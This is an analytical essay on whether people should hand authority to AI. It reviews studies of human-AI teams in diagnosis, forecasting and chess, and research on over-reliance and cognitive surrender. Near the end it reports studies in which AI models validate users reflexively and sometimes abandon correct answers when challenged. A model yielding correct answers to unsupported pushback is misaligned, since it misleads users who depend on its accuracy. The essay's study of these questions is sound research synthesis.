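People can judge some results, such as whether fewer babies die or trains arrive on time, without understanding how a government achieved them. A policy whose effects take forty years to appear would be much harder to judge, and harder still if the AI also produced the statistics.

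This became a public dispute among AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think people will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

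The report also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Executives at other companies rejected giving control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

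Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions. He doubts this, but thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true. He says this argument, which is very close to Estlund's, "applies word for word against governance by AI".

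Amodei distinguished governing from carrying out a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do such tasks more independently. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with the criticism. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

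Both sides say in public that people should govern, but they haven't settled where a task ends and governing begins. When the AI picks three drugs for one patient, it is doing a task. But if it works out which patients in a country get an expensive drug, and a minister signs the list because she can't improve on it, it is hard to say that she made the decision.

Companies and countries might also hand over power without concluding that they should. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, describes a company whose AI does nearly everything better than its human competitors, even when they use AI too. The company's managers only slow the AI down, so they have a strong incentive to step back, and competition pushes other companies to follow. Ball opposes this outcome, arguing in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of scientific or economic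 progress is worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy.

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover to AI but have no stable plan for avoiding one. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he says the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

People could also keep all their formal powers without understanding what they were deciding. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have become too complicated for them. Amodei's democratic safeguard doesn't prevent this, because voters can elect whomever they like and still have to ask an AI what their representatives have done.

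An online essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, proposes a way for people's decisions to remain their own. It starts from the many lives a person might lead and excludes some, such as those in which a superintelligence rewrites her brain or a brilliant swindler misleads her. In the remaining lives, she learns and changes her mind in ordinary ways, perhaps with harmless tools that help her think. A decision is legitimately hers if it reflects what she would decide across those lives taken together.

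This clearly explains what is wrong with manipulation. An AI that talks a woman into leaving her religion has taken the decision from her if she would have kept her faith in nearly all the lives she might have lived without the AI. By the same test, an AI that gives her what she would have chosen after years of reflection has respected her, even if she never did the reflecting. The essay concludes that superintelligence doesn't make human decisions unnecessary, because nothing can replace what the person herself would have decided.

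But only something like a superintelligence could work out what she would do in all those lives, and she couldn't check its answer. Under the essay's proposal, people would decide from within the imagined lives which of those lives should count. That doesn't help someone outside them find out whether the AI has followed the procedure. She would again be relying on a system because of its record, in an area where a record is hard to establish.

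The proposal also protects her decisions but not her abilities. Someone replying to the essay argues that a superintelligence would undermine free will in a different way, because people would defer to it instead of developing and keeping skills, possibly including impulse control. The woman in the imagined lives has learned from making difficult choices, but the real woman has asked the AI instead, so she might not recognise the imagined woman's decisions as ones she would make.

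## Do people add anything to a stronger AI?

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can improve on a stronger AI's answers, and for how long. Experiments can help answer this because researchers can score a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same problems.

### What a team needs to beat its stronger member

Suppose an AI gets 90% of cases right, a person gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. The person is right and the AI is wrong in 7% of cases, so a team that always knew whose answer to use would get 97% right. But if the team follows the person in a random fifth of cases and the AI in the rest, it gets 86% right, which is worse than the AI alone.

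A better AI makes the possible gain smaller and the possible harm larger:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect choice between the two** | 97% | 99.7% |
| **Following the person in a random fifth of cases** | 86% | 93.2% |
| **Most the person can add** | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| **Cost of the careless mix** | 4 points | 5.8 points |

Real people are better than random at choosing when to overrule the AI, but they have to be much better than random to improve on it. With the 90% AI, only the AI is right in 27% of cases, and only the person is right in 7%. To do as well as the AI alone, she has to be about four times as likely to overrule it when only she is right as when only the AI is right. With the 99% AI, she has to be about 42 times as likely.

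These figures hold only if the person and the AI find different cases hard. If they tend to struggle with the same ones, the team's highest possible accuracy is lower. For example, if the AI gets ten cases in 100 wrong and the person is right about only two of those ten, the team can't score above 92%.

The ceiling can also be higher than the table suggests. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a question has several possible answers, a team may settle on one that neither member first proposed. A doctor who suspects one disease and an AI that suggests another might compare their reasons and find that a third fits better.

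### Why confidence is a poor guide

An obvious way to choose is to follow whoever is more confident. This can fail even if both report their confidence accurately, so that they are right in 90% of the cases where they claim to be 90% sure. Here is a made-up example with 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Cases | Doctor | AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% sure of yes | 90% sure of yes | Yes in all 45 |
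| 5 | 90% sure of yes | 70% sure of no | No in all 5 |
| 5 | 70% sure of no | 90% sure of yes | No in all 5 |
| 45 | 70% sure of no | 70% sure of no | No in 30, yes in 15 |

The doctor answers yes 50 times and is right 45 times, and answers no 50 times and is right 35 times, as her confidence implies. The AI has the same record, so each gets 80 right. They disagree in ten cases, and each time the more confident one answers yes and is wrong, so following whoever is more confident gets 75 right. Someone who had noticed this pattern in past cases would answer no whenever the two disagreed, and get 85 right.

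Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning such probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging them or taking a majority vote, will in some situations do worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. The only exception is that the rule can safely switch to another member who is completely certain.

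The theorem shows that bad situations exist, but not how common they are. It means that a team can't rely on confidence alone and also needs evidence about how its members' mistakes are related. Without that evidence, the safe arrangement is to let the AI decide and have the person correct only obvious errors, which would leave most doctors with little to do.

### Counting the same evidence twice

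People can also go wrong when the AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, there is a 6.5% chance that the patient has the disease. If both do, and they used independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if they read the same X-ray and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 6.5%.

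Amin and colleagues model a person who always treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. With precision defined as in the knowledge-collapse model, let *P* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *H* the precision of her own evidence, and *A* the precision of the AI's. If λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, the average squared errors are:

AI alone: 1/(*P* + *A*)

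Person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*², where *T* = *P* + *H* + *A*

If λ is zero, the person always helps, because *T* is larger than *P* + *A*. As λ rises, she counts more evidence twice, and the AI soon does better without her. If *P* and *H* are equal, their formulas give these limits:

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | When the two together beat either alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | Until the AI's evidence is 5.7 times as precise as hers |
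| 25% | Until it is 2.6 times as precise |
| 45% | Until it is 1.5 times as precise |
| 67% | Only between 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise |
| 75% or more | Never |

A person who combined the evidence perfectly would keep adding something as long as she knew anything the AI didn't. In this model, then, the partnership would last longer if people reasoned better. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to notice shared evidence, and training AI to predict what people miss.

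They argue that λ stays roughly the same as AI improves, provided the AI draws on the same kinds of information. But λ would rise if doctors told the AI things that only they used to know. If the AI ended up with all of a doctor's evidence, she couldn't add anything, even with perfect reasoning.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The usual historical baseline is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone:

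| Experiments | Team compared with its better member, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and pool of participants, illustrate the last two rows. In identifying birds from photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given about 95% for the birds and 88% for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why people and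 the AI together did better than either alone on the birds but worse than the AI alone on the reviews.

This result mostly concerns people who use AI as an adviser. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to what most people mean by dividing the work. In those three, teams did slightly better than their best member, but the difference could be due to chance.

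Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 leaving out eight unusual experiments. This shortfall looks larger than the one in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The results suggest that better AI hasn't by itself made people and AI work together better.

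Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This result supports those who expect a lasting division of labour, but the researchers warn that other features of the experiments might explain it. They also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand.

Most of this research can't show whether people add anything to the AI. Of the 451 experiments in the analysis that compared teams with people alone, only 54 also measured the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports the same problem in its field. It also suggests that as machines improve, people may still add value but in different places, which an experiment with a fixed task would miss.

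Mowshowitz argues that a team of people and AI may not be worth its cost even if it outperforms the AI alone. Nielsen (2025) agrees in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, and expects AI to overtake ordinary professionals first, so that for a while only exceptional people will improve its work.

### Diagnosis

Some of the best recent tests come from medicine. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that using GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the doctors' scores, though GPT-4 alone did much better. Everett and colleagues responded in *From Tool to Teammate* with a version of GPT-4 designed to work through cases with doctors, which helped them more.

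In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses for each case. One group worked without AI, while the other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

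| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goh, GPT-4** | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| **Everett, customised GPT-4** | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| **Bentegeac, GPT-5** | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within each row. In every row the AI did best without the doctors.

In the kidney trial, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right in 178 cases, but doctors corrected only 85 of them. Just one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion from GPT-5. The doctors would have done better by accepting its suggestions more often.

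These cases were written summaries, and someone had already chosen the facts to include. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, and the trials didn't test whether AI could do that. The trials show that doctors added little to the AI's reasoning about a case that was already written up, which is only part of a doctor's job.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five AI models from 2024 or earlier 2,133 cases for which doctors had already made about 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a single doctor to all five models improved the results, even though the models together already did better than 85% of doctors.

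A formula combined everyone's ranked lists, so the doctors didn't have to decide when to trust the AI. It weighted each model, and the doctors as a group, by their accuracy on other cases. The team therefore had the evidence about its members' records that Peng and colleagues say it needs. The doctors' mistakes also differed enough from the models' to make the doctors' lists useful. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time.

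Doctors named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but did worse on the cases that the models missed. The best model missed 34% of cases, so a doctor could add roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. If a newer model missed only 3% and doctors still caught a third of those cases, they could add at most one point.

They might catch fewer than that. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while the paper's AI system stayed about as accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten published studies of doctors working with AI up to June 2025 that met its standards, and concluded that these teams did not consistently beat AI alone.

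### Forecasting and software

Forecasting world events may be harder for AI to dominate. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance that good forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

By mid-2026, AI was close to matching the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in a recent Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI came third. It estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. AI had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate it would catch up around the start of 2027. If it then stops improving, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right.

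These contests compare people with AI and don't test mixed teams. For numerical forecasts, giving a person's forecast some weight in an average with the AI's improves accuracy only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If they are equally accurate, almost any difference between their errors helps. If the person's typical error is twice the AI's, the correlation has to be below 0.5. Spiro's correlations were between models, so they don't show whether people's errors differ enough from AI's.

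In software, few studies seem to have directly compared people working with AI to AI alone, even among those that try to measure AI on real jobs. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on the labour market, discusses how evaluations should include people working with AI, but does not show whether they would do better than AI alone.

Software is unusual because tests can show whose program to use. If a company tests both the AI's program and the programmer's and keeps whichever passes, an AI that succeeds 90% of the time and a programmer who succeeds 70% of the time can together reach the full 97%. A bad attempt by the programmer wastes money but doesn't spoil a good program from the AI. However, the company could also ask the AI to try again, which would help more than adding the programmer if the second attempt succeeded in more than 70% of the cases where the first failed. The programmer may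 still be needed to notice when the tests check for the wrong thing.

### Who should choose between them

Someone who chooses between a team's members might need to be an expert. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested this in chess. It paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two programs preferred different moves, a third party chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

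They first used versions of Maia and Leela that were about equally strong. The average scores were:

| Who chose the move | Score per game |
|---|---|
| **Nobody: Leela played alone** | 0.35 |
| **Nobody: Maia played alone** | 0.40 |
| **A strong chess engine** | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| **A network trained on the team's results** | 0.54 |
| **An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue** | 0.80 |

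The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it could have played its own moves, yet it was worse at choosing than the trained network. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to play it. It could therefore choose moves that only a much stronger player could follow up.

The network saw only the board position, not the suggested moves, and learned which program tended to do better in similar positions. It still learned some chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack. The researchers conclude that people who manage strong AI should still learn the subject, though they don't need to know more than the AI. But the same result suggests that a person needn't do the choosing.

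They then made Leela stronger and left Maia as it was. With a moderate gap, both the engine and the network still improved slightly on Leela alone, and this time the engine chose better. With larger gaps, neither improved on Leela alone. The oracle still did, by using Maia's moves in a few positions where they mattered a great deal. So a much weaker partner could still help, but neither the engine nor the network could identify those positions during a real game.

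The oracle makes the gain look easier to achieve than it is, because it could predict the opponent's replies. The experiment also used a program in place of real people, who can explain their ideas and study their partner's weaknesses, as the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament had done.

### What a minute of human time adds

Researchers could measure people's contribution more directly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes scoring the team's performance as a function of the computing it uses and the minutes of human time it gets:

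*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the team's score, *K* is the computing budget, and *L* is human time. When *L* is zero, *Y* is the score of the AI alone, and when *K* is zero, it is the score of the person alone. The value of an extra minute of human time is how much it changes *Y*.

Suppose an AI scores 90 alone, 93 with ten minutes of a doctor's time and 94 with twenty. The first ten minutes add 0.3 points each, and the next ten add 0.1 each. If a new model scores 97 alone but 96.5 with ten minutes of the same doctor's time, each minute lowers the score by 0.05 points. Measuring the points added per minute resembles the $1,000 test for telling when a field has entered the AI period, but it would show the doctor's contribution shrinking before it disappeared.

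The measure depends on who the person is and how much practice she has had with the system, and it doesn't track what she learns or forgets. Andreas Haupt, who works on the project, hopes such tests would change what companies build. He argues that if developers measure only how well AI does human tasks on its own, they will improve that and neglect how well it works with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. The Stanford team is still preparing its evaluations, so it has no scores yet.

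### When the AI is much stronger

As AI improves, people's contributions will become harder to detect in experiments. Suppose a trial compares an AI that gets 99% of cases right with a team in which someone always chooses perfectly, so that the team gets 99.7%. The trial would need about 2,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team captured only a tenth of that gain, the trial would need about 300,000 in each group. The kidney trial had 556 case evaluations in total. So even if a trial finds that people add nothing measurable to such an AI, they might still occasionally save a life.

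The answer key in the study by Zöller and colleagues is another problem. The people who submitted the cases supplied the diagnoses that counted as correct, and an expert panel approved them. If an AI came to know more than the panel, some of its right answers would be marked wrong, and doctors would get credit for making the same mistake as the panel.

Average accuracy also hides rare weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe a Go program that played far better than any person but lost to another program designed to exploit its blind spots. People could easily beat that second program. A trial on ordinary cases would almost never include such an attack, so it might show that doctors add nothing to an AI even if they could protect it from attempts to fool it.

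## Can people tell when to trust an AI that knows more?

Someone who is less accurate than an AI on average could still make it safe for other people to defer to it, if they could reliably notice when it is wrong. But noticing a mistake seems to take the knowledge that the person lacks. A patient, for example, would need much of her doctor's medical knowledge to tell which of the doctor's diagnoses were wrong.

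Researchers call the skill of knowing when to trust an AI "appropriate reliance." *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice.

To match an AI's accuracy, people who sometimes overrule it have to be much more likely to do so when it is wrong than when it is right. On yes-or-no questions, if the AI is right 75% of the time, they have to be three times as likely.

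In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the asking prices of 16 used cars, with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before but weren't dealers. They overruled 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, and judged 64% of the cars correctly. They would have judged 60% correctly if they had overruled the AI equally often but at random, and 75% if they had always accepted its advice.

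People have ways to judge experts without knowing as much as they do. They can look at an expert's record, ask someone else, check the result or listen to the reasons.

### Track records

A patient who knows no anatomy can still count how many of a surgeon's patients survived. People respond to such records when they see them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which laypeople used a model's predictions about speed dates. Participants' trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy they observed themselves.

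People often don't find out how accurate a chatbot's answers are. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner can learn to ignore the display because she sees when each cycle ends. Someone who asks a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell may never find out whether the answer was good.

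Checking a few answers doesn't help much either. An AI that is right 90% of the time will get five answers in a row right 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that an AI is wrong less than 1% of the time, someone would have to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes. Most users can't check that many, though professional testers can.

Even a long record covers only the kinds of question the testers asked. In October 2026 the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

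In a test commissioned by a nonprofit, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and Claude one in three. Claude does well on many harder tasks, so a voter couldn't have predicted this from its general reputation. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers, and any such change also makes past error rates less useful for judging an AI.

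### Second opinions

A voter who doubts one chatbot can ask another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right:

| | Mistakes independent | Mistakes correlate at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions on which the AIs disagree** | 18 | 4 |
| **Mistakes by the first AI that the second exposes** | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
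| **Chance that an answer is right if they agree** | 98.8% | 91.7% |

The 0.77 is the average correlation that Spiro found between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It measures errors in probabilities, so the table only illustrates what a correlation that high could do to yes-or-no answers. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

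Asking a person may not avoid shared biases either. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to forecast too high or too low on roughly the same subjects as the models. Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing, though the comparison covers only five subject areas. The Metaculus community's combined forecast was still much more accurate overall, with about half the average squared error of the best model.

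AI tools can also make the same mistake because they share a source. Late in the midterm campaign, someone circulated a video, probably altered with AI, that made an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim when the watchdog NewsGuard tested them, so a voter who consulted all three would have found that they agreed. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, AFP found that the tools cited the fact-checkers instead.

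People tend to trust an AI's advice more when its assessments agree, even if agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In the used-car experiment, the AI combined one assessment based on the photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but overrule wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference to what people did. Both assessments came from the same model, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed.

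It is usually reasonable to treat agreement between two AIs as some evidence that they are right. But users don't know how much the two have in common, and the companies that build them may not know either. A voter would do better to get her second opinion from a different kind of source, such as the state's election website.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very long number can take enormous effort, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. Formal proofs can also be much easier to check than to find.

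Voting deadlines are also easy to check. When someone asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them might have been unable to vote, but could have found the correct dates on an official website.

People often don't check, though. Lack and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to see whether the source supports them. Checking also uses up the time people hoped to save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies of 2,691 people, who expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds on simple tasks. AI saved them an average of 7.5 seconds, so a ten-second check would have made using it slower than working without it.

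A list of sources can also make an answer look as if someone has checked it. In 2026, the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes its finding that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding depends partly on that model's judgment.

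People can't quickly check many important answers. The doctor of 2045 can see whether her patient recovers, but only after she has prescribed the drugs, and one recovery doesn't show that the drugs caused it.

### Reading the AI's reasons

Many chatbots now display a version of their reasoning before they answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this mostly encourages people to defer to the system instead of helping them judge its answer. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" resembles a person thinking, so readers start to treat the system as a mind. That alone doesn't make them defer, since people wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. They defer when they also think the mind is better than their own. Decades of publicity about machines beating experts have encouraged that belief. But the displayed reasoning may not reflect how the system reached its answer,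 and users often see only a summary. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking AI for its reasons.

Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't include an experiment. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did run one. They gave high-school graduates eight science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and participants had to say whether it was right. Exactly half were. There were 25 people in each group, and their reported scores imply these rates:

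| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer only** | 61% | 53% |
| **A summary of the AI's reasoning** | 65% | 52% |
| **The AI's full reasoning** | 76% | 55% |
| **An argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% |
| **Arguments for and against the answer** | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support a weaker conclusion about the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. The groups were small, so differences of a few points could be chance. Even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

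Showing people arguments for and against an answer was the only method that clearly led them to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But this works only if the AI seriously argues against its own answer. A company selling a drug, for example, could have its AI list only a few weak objections.

Some flaws in an AI's reasoning are much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. They also reported errors in 16% of the reasoning that had none.

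Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To spot an omission, they have to know what should have been there, which is difficult when the AI knows more than they do. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that AI models produced without any tampering. A confident tone made readers less likely to notice errors, though it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

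### Following wrong advice

People also follow wrong advice when they could have worked out the answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", which means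 adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could consult it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, an average of about 51%. So even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped people slightly overall, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. People without it rated their confidence at 65%, about 20 points above their score, while people with it rated theirs at 77%, about 26 points above.

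Paying people for right answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. They still accepted most of the wrong ones, and few questions outside a laboratory come with such quick feedback.

AI also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could ask it declined 6%. In the replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

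In the second experiment, people without AI got 28% of the answers right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while those with AI got 10% right and rated theirs at 76. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people with AI got 17% right but still declined to answer only 2% of the time.

These experiments show that a fluent answer can remove the doubt that might have made someone look further. A doctor who is unsure about a dangerous treatment, for example, will order another test only if she notices that she is unsure. The experiments don't show how often AI misleads people, since newer models got most of the film questions right.

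People can also trust AI too little. The used-car buyers rejected more than a quarter of the good advice, and the kidney specialists in the trial of GPT-5 corrected fewer than half of the mistakes that its suggestions could have fixed. The specialists had expertise and had already written down an answer, which may be why they were harder to persuade than people solving puzzles.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They collected 936 examples of that use. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that people with more confidence in AI applied less critical thinking to its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills applied more.

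The workers described their own thinking, so the survey can't show whether they caught more errors or whether confidence caused the difference. Checking less is also sensible if the AI is reliable at the task. But if the pattern holds, people who know less about a subject, and feel less sure of themselves, will check less.

### Objecting to an answer

When a human expert says something doubtful, a layperson can object, and a good expert will explain the claim or admit a mistake. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tests how 14 AI models respond to objections. The researchers gave each model 2,310 scenarios in which a simulated user rejected its answer with a remark such as "That's completely false", and classified the 32,340 replies.

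The models were usually polite whether or not they gave way. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology, but kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they still kept the claim. How often they dropped a claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

The study doesn't assess whether the models were right to keep their answers. The objections contained no evidence, so a good adviser would usually have kept a correct answer. Users need a model that changes its answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If it almost never does, or does so just as often when it is right, objecting tells them very little about whether the answer is correct. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after the question "are you sure?",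 and became less accurate on average.

When users challenged the models' health advice, the models referred them to another authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies. That is sensible while doctors can judge the advice for themselves, but in 2045 the patient's doctor might ask the same AI.

### Feeling that one understands

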